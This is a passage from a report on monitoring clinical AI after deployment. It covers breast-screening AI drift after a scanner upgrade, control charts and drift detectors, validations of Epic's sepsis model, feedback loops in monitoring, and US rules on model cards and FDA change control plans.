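The rule does not account for how many women the service can see. More than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer, so almost all recalls are false positives. To bring Mia's recall rate down to 9%, the vendor would have needed a specificity of about 91.6%, and Mia would have missed more cancers. The screening service, not a formula, should decide whether fewer recalls justify missing more cancers. Police forces make a similar judgement when they set a threshold for face matches.

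Recalibration also needs labels. The vendor used 118 cancers for the older software version and 97 for the newer one, and the researchers had to supply 35 extra post-upgrade cancers because too few were available. They also did not wait for a clear screen three years later before counting a woman screened after the upgrade as healthy. Aberdeen's readers found about 150 cancers a year, so a service that upgraded every scanner on the same day would need nearly eight months to collect 97. The researchers doubt that many centres have the data or expertise to reset a threshold, and they suggest a national framework with representative datasets. Roger Staff, head of imaging physics at NHS Grampian, described the technology as "not quite 'plug and play'" in the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence*.

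### Watching the share of recalls

Detecting the problem is much faster than fixing it, because an operator can count how many women the AI recommends for recall without knowing which of them have cancer. This is a form of label-free monitoring, and a control chart can show whether a week's count is unusual.

Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and the AI normally recalls 13% of them, or 65. The standard deviation of a share *p̄* among *n* women is √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*), which is about 1.5 percentage points here. The convention is to put the control limits three standard deviations either side of the normal rate:

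$$0.13 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{500}} = 0.13 \pm 0.045$$

The upper limit is about 17.5%, so the chart signals an alarm at 88 recalls or more. The lower limit is about 8.5%, or 42 recalls. If the system is unchanged, its recall rate will cross a limit about once in seven years.

If the rate triples to 39%, the AI recalls about 195 women in the first week, and an alarm is practically certain. Even at 23.8%, the lowest monthly rate in Aberdeen after the upgrade, the chance that the chart gives no alarm in the first week is less than one in a thousand.

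Aberdeen's scanners did not all change at once, although the calculation above assumes they did. If the 500 women are spread evenly over five scanners and only one is upgraded, the overall rate rises to 18.2%, just above the limit, and the chance of an alarm in the first week is about two in three. With a separate chart for each scanner, the limit is wider, at about 23%, because each scanner sees only 100 women. But the upgraded scanner's rate is 39%, so it crosses the limit almost every week. Separate charts also produce more false alarms, perhaps one every two years across the five.

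In London, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 NHS sites belonging to two screening services, as described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They had chosen the thresholds using images from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. Cancer outcomes were not yet available after about two weeks, so the team reviewed the recall rate. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

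The team had aimed for an AI rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. After the team reset the thresholds, the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, meeting the target, and to 10% at the second, missing it by 3.3 points.

Kelly and colleagues report a second case of scanners affecting an AI. In their larger set of past images, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. This comparison is weaker than Aberdeen's because the two machines imaged different women, but it involves another developer's AI.

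### What the chart misses

A control chart for the recall rate is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rises from 13% to 15%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is about 6%, and the service will wait about four months on average for one. Real data also vary more than the formula assumes. In London the mix of women varied so much from week to week that the researchers found drift hard to see. Limits that allow only for chance will then be too narrow and give more false alarms, but wider limits will hide more changes. Plotting the human readers' rate beside the AI's helps, because a change in the mix of women should affect both.

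A more serious problem is that the AI could stop detecting cancers without this being visible on the chart. Human readers would detect about four cancers among 500 women. If a scanner upgrade made the AI miss all of them but left its false positives unchanged, the AI would recall about 61 women a week instead of 65, which is still far above the chart's lower limit of 42.

Only outcomes can reveal that failure, and they come slowly. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 91% to 81% takes about 80 cancers, or 20 weeks at this service, by the sample-size formula for a known baseline. Interval cancers may take up to three years to appear. Hospitals that check sepsis warnings against patients' later diagnoses also have to wait for outcomes, but not as long.

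The chart can also fail if software automatically resets the threshold to hold the recall rate at 13%, because the line then stays flat however the images change. The service would have to chart the threshold instead.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Tests on the input data have the opposite weakness, because many of the shifts they detect are harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called D3M, which uses disagreement between versions of the same model and is meant to react only to harmful shifts.

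The developer trains the model with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over class scores. In most networks, the last layer turns the extracted features into one fixed set of scores. The distribution lets the monitor draw many slightly different sets of answers, all plausible given the training data. The average of the distribution is the model's prediction.

The next step is to find out how much disagreement is normal. The monitor takes a random group of *m* cases held back from training, draws *K* sets of answers and counts how often each set differs from the model's actual predictions. It keeps the highest rate of disagreement:

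$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}$$

Here *ȳ* is the model's prediction for a case and *ŷ* is the answer in the *k*th set. Repeating this for many groups gives a reference range. In use, the monitor calculates φ for *m* new cases without labels and raises an alarm if φ is higher than, say, 90% of the reference values. The reasoning is that a shift is probably harmless if the plausible answers still agree on the new cases, and probably harmful if they don't.

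Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model is known to do worse after the shift: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a standard set of small photographs with a later replica, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The figures show how often each method detected the shift from 10 and from 50 cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

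| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| Black box shift detection, which compares the model's outputs | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |

D3M performs about as well as Detectron overall. It is more practical because Detectron needs further training for each check, as well as the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. The method in the bottom row is closest to the control chart's approach. On the photographs it did no better than chance, since a method with a 10% false-alarm rate will report a change about 10% of the time even when nothing has changed.

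The most direct test of harmless shifts used a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. The researchers trained it on data from before 2018 and tracked it over half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while the rival methods raised more. When the researchers trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance clearly fell and all the methods detected it.

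The researchers acknowledge that D3M's results were noisy on small samples. On the heart data, it detected the shift less often with 20 cases (25%) than with 10, and results varied widely between runs. It needs careful tuning, because pushing one setting too far makes it detect every shift but also raise false alarms. Its mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift.

A screening service can't attach D3M to a vendor's closed product, because the developer has to build the special last layer and run the calibration. D3M also varies only the last layer, so all its sampled answers rest on the same extracted features. If new scanner software distorted those features, the answers might agree with one another and still be wrong.

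### GEMINI: the AI in live use

Aberdeen went on to use Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. All had the usual two human readers. Senior readers looked again at the 1,345 cases in which Mia recommended recall and the first two readers had not. These reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening found. The researchers also simulated other ways of using the AI. Their main design combined the live extra check with a simulated replacement of some second readings. Under this design, detection rose by 10.4% and the readers' workload fell by up to 31%, with no rise in recalls.

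Because of the earlier finding, the team paused all changes to the scanners' hardware and software during the seven-month study. Such a pause isn't practical for a screening programme that runs for years.

In the trial, Mia recalled 14.6% of women, against 13.0% in the earlier study, and the cause remains unsettled. de Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a change of scanner software before the trial began (the scanners were by then on version 1.10). The gap is more than four standard errors with samples this large, so chance in the sampling of women can't explain it, although a different mix of women might. Mia had also moved from version 2.0.1 to version 3. On a weekly chart for 500 women, a rate of 14.6% would cause an alarm about one week in thirty, so the service would need to combine many weeks of data to detect the increase.

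The vendor had recommended recalibrating before the start. Because of time and governance constraints, the team instead used thresholds derived from the older Aberdeen images. An operator may know that a test or adjustment is due and still not have time to do it.

In another fault, an old coding error made the IT system end a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The human readers' recall and cancer-detection rates were almost the same for these women as for the rest, so a chart of recall rates could not have revealed the gap. A daily count of the mammograms the AI had read would have revealed it.

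For future changes to scanners, the researchers suggest monitoring that could include realistic breast phantoms, objects that imitate breast tissue under X-ray. Unlike stored cases, which test only the model, a phantom tests the whole chain, including the scanner. Staff could scan it before and after an upgrade, and because the phantom stays the same, a different score would point to the scanner. A phantom can't reproduce the variety of real breasts, so it would complement the chart and the outcome data.

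Mia is not in routine use across Britain. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the NHS breast-screening programme, and the EDITH trial will test it at sites across the country.

### What the guidance asks of adopters

The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* tells adopters to assess a developer's updates and to monitor a technology continuously for drift. They should also help the developer monitor the technology after sale, and report concerns through their own risk-management process, to the developer and to the Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA uses to collect reports of problems with medical products. The guidance does not specify a statistic, sample size or alarm limit. By this account, DCB0160, the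 standard behind the legal duty in England and Wales, would not have bound Aberdeen, which is in Scotland.

The guidance warns that drift can build up bias against some groups of patients, and that an adopter may face legal action under the Equality Act 2010. Checking for this bias is hard in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the AI with human readers in one group takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers from that group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At Aberdeen's rate, the entire service would need a year or more to detect that many cancers. One hospital could probably never collect enough cases from a small ethnic minority on its own.

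The duties in the guidance also don't cover the Aberdeen upgrade. The AI's developer had issued no update to assess, and the guidance's examples of drift do not include a change of equipment. The scanner's manufacturer can't be expected to know which AI will read its images, and the AI's developer may not hear that a hospital has upgraded a scanner. Only the hospital deals with both. It can detect this kind of change without statistics, because the image headers record the software version and a simple script could alert staff the first time a new one appears.

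## Sepsis prediction: hospitals that check a vendor's model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and because early treatment saves lives, many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk throughout the day. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Hospitals are in a good position to check the vendor's claims because they usually know within days which patients developed sepsis, whereas a breast-screening service may wait three years to learn which cancers its AI missed.

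### Michigan's test of the first version

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores for their own hospital's patients with what happened to those patients. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

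The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and was about 0.95 for Mia in Aberdeen. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since patients had gone without timely antibiotics in only 183 of those 843 stays.

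Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before it relies on the model. But tuning the alert threshold can't explain the gap. A different threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. A hospital could raise the AUROC only by changing the model itself, and version 1 had fixed coefficients.

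Later researchers offered better explanations. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic had also checked the model against nonclinical labels, such as billing codes, rather than clinical signs of sepsis. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients whom doctors have already begun to treat, so Epic's figures may have been accurate but of little use to a ward. Version 1's performance also varied greatly between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

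### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the update from version 1 to version 2 at four American health systems. After the switch, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept scoring the same patients without triggering alerts, so the researchers could compare both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, of which 7,401 involved sepsis.

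Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, based on three sites, so this time the vendor's claim was about right. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would still have lacked the local information it needed to use the model.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
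|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Cases caught if those count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The third row matters most for an operator. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch far fewer than 60%, and its staff would see no sign of the shortfall on the screen.

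The last two rows come from a limitation in the product. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up three in ten sepsis cases at Michigan. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing the model's predictions, since there was hardly anything left to predict. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the software helps should count them. The bottom row does this by multiplying the 60% by the share of cases that remained.

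False alarms are still common. At the 60% threshold, Michigan would flag about 6,100 of its 32,642 encounters, or roughly 50 a day, and about 800 of those patients, or one in eight, would have sepsis. The proportion was about the same in 2021, although version 2 catches a larger share of the cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

The burden looks heavier if a hospital counts alerts instead of patients. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient at Michigan typically had 93 of them. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to check 69 scores above the threshold at Michigan, and 24 at Emory, to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report correct but very different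 figures for the same model if one counts patients and the other counts scores.

The model did worse at the two large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, where fewer of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. The researchers found no sign that the model performed unusually badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. They did not test whether it reduces deaths.

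By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, that used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

Wong and colleagues used hospital records to identify which patients had sepsis, following a standard clinical definition that requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when doctors order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics. The sepsis label therefore depends partly on doctors' decisions, which the model is meant to influence.

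Suppose an alert makes a doctor order a culture and antibiotics for a mildly unwell patient. If the patient's organ function also dips, the records now show sepsis and the alert looks correct, even though the patient might never have met the definition without it. The model can also look better than it is because the definition can't identify patients whom the staff never treated, so the test doesn't count a miss when both the model and the doctors overlook someone.

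A correct alert can also look false. A doctor who responds to it may treat the infection early enough to prevent organ failure, and the patient then has no sepsis on record.

The researchers had two reasons to think the first problem was small. The rate of sepsis at each site stayed in line with earlier years after version 2 arrived, and the hospitals changed nothing in their procedures except the version that triggered alerts. These checks are sensible, but they compare version 2 with a period when version 1 was already alerting doctors, so they can't reveal a distortion common to both periods. The comparison between the versions also favours version 2, because only its alerts could prompt the orders that produce a label. This bias may have widened the gap between the versions, but it is unlikely to explain the gap, which appeared at all four sites. Running both versions silently would have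 been fairer, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the FDA, work through the second problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their case study uses a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

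In an invented example of this effect, the model flags 200 patients. Without follow-up, 100 of them have a 60% risk of returning and 100 have a 20% risk, so 80 would return. The model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is therefore 40%, and the hospital approved the model on that basis. Doctors then book follow-ups for 80 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the others, and follow-up halves a patient's risk. Only 54 of the 200 return, so the PPV appears to be 27%. A standard test would almost certainly signal an alarm, although the model is as good as before and the follow-ups have prevented 26 readmissions.

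Counting only the patients who had no follow-up doesn't solve the problem. Of these 100 patients, 20 are at high risk and 80 at lower risk, and 28 return. The PPV is then 28%, because the doctors have removed most of the high-risk patients from the group. Among patients the model did not flag, the error makes the model look better. Doctors tend to book follow-ups for the riskiest of them, so the rest do better than the model's record at approval would suggest, which can hide a real decline.

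### Randomisation and other remedies

Feng and colleagues propose to monitor what would have happened under a given treatment. If *a* is the treatment (1 for follow-up, 0 for none) and *Y*(*a*) is the outcome the patient would have under it, the monitor checks that

$$\Pr\big(Y(a) = v \mid \hat y(a) = v\big) \ge c_{av} \quad \text{for } a, v \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *ŷ*(*a*) is the model's prediction under treatment *a*, and *c* is the lowest value the hospital accepts. When *v* = 1, the expression is the PPV, and when *v* = 0, it is the share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital. In the example, the question is whether 40% of flagged patients would still return if nobody had follow-up.

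A hospital can estimate this from ordinary records by weighting the patients. In the example, one in five high-risk patients went without follow-up, so each of these 20 counts as five patients. Four in five lower-risk patients went without it, so each of these 80 counts as 1.25. The 12 readmissions among the high-risk patients then count as 60, and the 16 among the lower-risk patients count as 20. That makes 80 readmissions in 200 patients, which is 40% again.

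The method fails if doctors treat every high-risk patient, because no untreated patients are left to represent that group. Even before that point, the hospital can learn less about the model from its records as staff respond better to it. The method also assumes that the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. If a doctor books a follow-up because a patient seems confused and nobody writes that down, the weights are wrong.

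The alternative is to assign treatment at random, so that a patient's risk has no influence on who gets it. In the same example, if the hospital flags 200 patients a month and randomly sends one in ten home without follow-up, it needs about 182 such patients, or nine months of data, to detect a fall in PPV from 40% to 30% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If follow-up halves the risk, about 36 of these patients will return to hospital because they were not followed up. An ethics committee could accept this only while there was real doubt about whether follow-up worked.

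Hospitals cannot withhold antibiotics for sepsis at random. But a hospital switching between versions of a model could randomly choose which version triggers the alerts for each patient and record both scores for everyone. Every patient would still have an alert system, and neither version would have the advantage of influencing all the labels.

Choosing what to monitor is also difficult. An average PPV is easy to explain but can hide a decline in one group. Separate limits for each group would catch that, but they require more data before the model can go into use and a correction for running many tests at once. The strictest criterion that Feng and colleagues consider requires that the model not be overconfident about any kind of patient. If the tolerance is 10 points, a model breaks the limit if it predicts a risk of 80% for patients whose true risk is 65%, or 10% for patients whose true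 risk is 30%. This criterion is the most sensitive to change, but an alarm may come from a very small group, or from a flaw the model already had when the hospital approved it.

The researchers list other distortions, some of which seem to resemble those in sepsis prediction. Staff may consult the model only for difficult cases, which makes it look worse than it is. They may also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model earlier rated them high risk, which makes the prediction come true.

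### Monitoring as a pair of tests

The formal comparison that Dolin and colleagues recommend has two stages. A hospital first checks whether its data have changed, and goes on to the second stage only if they have. It then checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate. If so, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects new labels from them to recalibrate the model.

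The hypotheses are different at each stage. In the first, the null hypothesis is that the two periods have the same distribution, *p*₀ = *p*₁. In the second, with *M* for performance and τ for the tolerated drop, it is that *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ. The researchers list a range of tests for the first stage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a general-purpose one for a single measurement. It takes the share of patients below each value in each period and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

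$$D = \max_x \left|F_0(x) - F_1(x)\right|$$

With 1,000 patients in each period, a gap of more than about 6.1 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If 50% of patients have a sepsis score below 10 in spring and 43% in autumn, the test signals a change.

With 50,000 patients in each period, the limit falls to about 0.9 points, so a big health system will detect changes too small to matter. The second stage therefore needs a tolerance. The test also assumes that observations are independent, but repeated scores for the same patient are not. A thousand typical patients at Michigan produce about 93,000 scores. An analyst who treated each score as a separate patient would set the limit at 0.6 points and get false alarms nearly all the time.

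The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Tests lose power when they compare many variables at once, and testing only the inputs relies on the assumption that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, which nobody can confirm without labels.

The feedback problem affects this scheme as well. When a hospital compares the months before a model's release with the months after, doctors' responses to the alerts will have changed the link between a patient's condition and the outcome, and the formal test will detect this as drift. The change is real, but it may have happened because the model works. The hospital can avoid much of the problem by taking the baseline after release, once staff are used to the alerts, but it then loses the comparison with the version it approved on paper.

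### Which hospitals test

Most of the hospitals in these studies belong to universities with statisticians on the staff. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) covers hospitals across the country, using a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of these got models from the company that supplied their health-record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% reported evaluating them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% reported doing so for bias.

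Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system, so those that don't test are more often independent, short of money and dependent on a vendor. The hospitals reported these figures themselves. A single check before installation would count as an evaluation, so the share that tests again after each update is probably lower.

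The usual objection to requiring more is that small hospitals lack the staff and the cases, and a simple calculation supports the point about cases. A hospital with 3,000 encounters a year would see about 100 sepsis cases at the average rate in the four-system study. It would need about 191 cases, nearly two years' worth, to detect a fall in the model's sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Emory's six hospitals recorded 191 cases in about a week.

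Twenty such small hospitals that pooled their results would reach 191 cases in five weeks. They could do this through a registry or a shared testing service, without exchanging patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and only the results were combined. With that design, one group of specialists can write the protocol for every hospital, which also answers most of the objection about staff.

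The study also shows the limits of pooling, which works best when every hospital runs the same version with the same settings. Version 2 lets each hospital fine-tune the model, and all four systems in the study did this, so they were running four different models. The researchers could not say how version 2 performs without fine-tuning. A pooled average of such models is a poor guide to how any one of them performs, and the sites' results differed so much that the researchers advise each hospital to run its own evaluation.

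Pooling through research projects is also slow. The four-system study appeared in February 2026, more than three years after Epic released version 2 and about a year after the end of the period its data covered. A standing service could presumably report faster, but there seems to be little published evidence on how such services perform.

A small hospital might realistically leave the search for bad updates to a pooled scheme and do only the simple checks itself. It could plot its weekly alert count on a control chart and set its own threshold from a year or two of past cases instead of copying another hospital's.

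### What the 2026 rule takes away

To test a model, a hospital needs to know what the vendor built it from and when it last changed. Federal rules briefly helped hospitals find this out. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record systems. Hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so developers have a strong reason to meet ONC's criteria.

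ONC's HTI-1 rule added a criterion for "decision support interventions", which replaced an older criterion on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). The new criterion covered predictive tools, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that supports decisions with models that "derive relationships from training or example data". A sepsis score supplied with a certified record system fits that description.

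Developers had to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied as part of certified systems. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that these were also known as AI model cards. The attributes included the tool's purpose, input data and measured performance, as well as how the developer monitored its validity over time and how often it issued updates. An operator needs the last two to time its own tests. Organisations could use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*. HTI-1 did not require hospitals to run a test.

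ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model cards in December 2025 (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* is its page on the proposal). The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC retreated from much of the proposal and removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned. It did not retreat on predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists what developers no longer have to do:

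- support source attributes for their tools
- let users see and modify those attributes
- manage the risks of predictive tools under the certification criterion
- keep up these duties as a condition of staying certified
- submit plans for testing their products in real-world use

Developers must still report real-world test results, but only for certain software interfaces that exchange data between systems. According to another law-firm summary, Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), the yearly review of the AI documentation also ends.

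ONC's reasons for removing the requirements include developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with them. That may well be true, but it is a weak argument. A nurse responding to an alert has no use for a description of the training data, but the people who decide whether to install the model and those who check it afterwards need one, and a hospital may have only two or three of them.

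TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion as it was. Other commenters warned that deregulation would move the work from developers to hospitals without reducing it. ONC replied that customers are probably already paying for the removed functions and may now see their cost separately. In its impact analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

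Developers must still comply with their customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for tools that count as medical devices, FDA requirements. For most other tools, the contract is now a hospital's main way to get the information that the model card contained. A hospital could ask for a version number with every score, notice before each update, a description of the training data and the right to run the old version silently beside the new one. Large health systems have the bargaining power to get such terms, but the survey suggests that the hospitals least likely to test are mostly those with the least bargaining power.

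## Medical devices: deciding whether an updated algorithm may be released

In the United States, the FDA usually reviews software that counts as a medical device before hospitals can buy it. That review covers the version the manufacturer submits, and the manufacturer may have a better one ready a month later.

Once a regulator has found an algorithm safe and effective, it can authorise only that version, but then every improvement has to wait for another review. It can instead let the manufacturer sell an algorithm that goes on learning, but then hospitals may soon be using a version that no regulator has examined. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "update problem". It rarely arises with drugs, because a pill does not change after approval.

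Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to prioritise monitoring risks. According to Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warned of costly mistakes from parameter updates that often go unrecognised and from new types of data. New types of data are also a danger for a locked algorithm, as Aberdeen's scanners showed.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

By 2019, the FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms, and significant changes usually needed a new review. Its discussion paper that year proposed letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan would describe how the algorithm might change and how the manufacturer would make each change safely. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes and would only need to document them.

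The FDA thought it might need new legal powers for this, and Congress provided them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer no longer needs a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The agency issued draft guidance in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025 and keeps the same three-part plan. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, an August 2024 draft applies the idea to devices without AI.

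The scheme has narrowed since 2019, when the FDA was willing to consider plans under which software that spots early signs of a disease would later help make a definite diagnosis. The statute now requires the device to stay within its intended use, and the FDA generally wants it to keep the same indications for use, meaning the same conditions and patients. Under the 2019 paper, manufacturers would also have reported their updates to the FDA periodically. Under the 2024 text, they record each change in their own quality system and summarise the changes for the FDA if they later submit a new application.

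The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The 2024 guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, limited to a few specific ones that the manufacturer can test
- a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
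- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together

Changes that may suit a plan include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from other makes or versions of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer had too little data. The manufacturer must say whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same update. A plan may allow local adaptation, so two hospitals could have different versions of the same product.

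The FDA uses invented devices to show which changes need a new application. One device analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two such phones without a new application, but must submit one to use a heat-sensing camera or to sell the software directly to patients. Another device recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer makes a planned change but has to determine the correct answers by a method that differs from the protocol, so it probably needs a new application.

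The FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes, according to Healthcare Dive, but the total number is harder to find. A hospital can check whether its own device has a plan, because the FDA recommends that the label and the public summary of the review mention it.

### Who runs the tests

The manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model, runs the tests, compares the versions and decides whether the new one has met the pass marks. The FDA reviews the method in advance but does not intend to reassess the adequacy of changes made under the plan.

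Outsiders review only the test method, not the data or the verdict, so these tests are not independent in the strong sense. The FDA wants the test data kept separate from the training data and generally collected at different sites. This guards against a model that has memorised its training examples, but the manufacturer still chooses the sites.

If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, for example, a file was corrupted, but each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass. An update with a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

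### Showing that an update is no worse

In another of the FDA's invented examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

The condition on sensitivity calls for a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin and requires the manufacturer to disprove it. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the two versions are equal, so a manufacturer could pass by testing so few cases that no difference is significant.

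The FDA leaves the figures open, so suppose the margin is five percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on 400 recorded episodes of instability. They disagree on 40, and the old version is right on 22 of these and the new one on 18, so the new version is one point worse in the sample. The lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$-0.01 - 1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{40 - 4^2/400}}{400} = -0.036$$

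The true loss is unlikely to exceed 3.6 points, so the update passes. If the manufacturer uses only 100 episodes, and the versions disagree on 10 and each is right on five of those, they look equally good. But the lower limit is −5.2 points, so the update fails, and the manufacturer no longer benefits from using a small sample.

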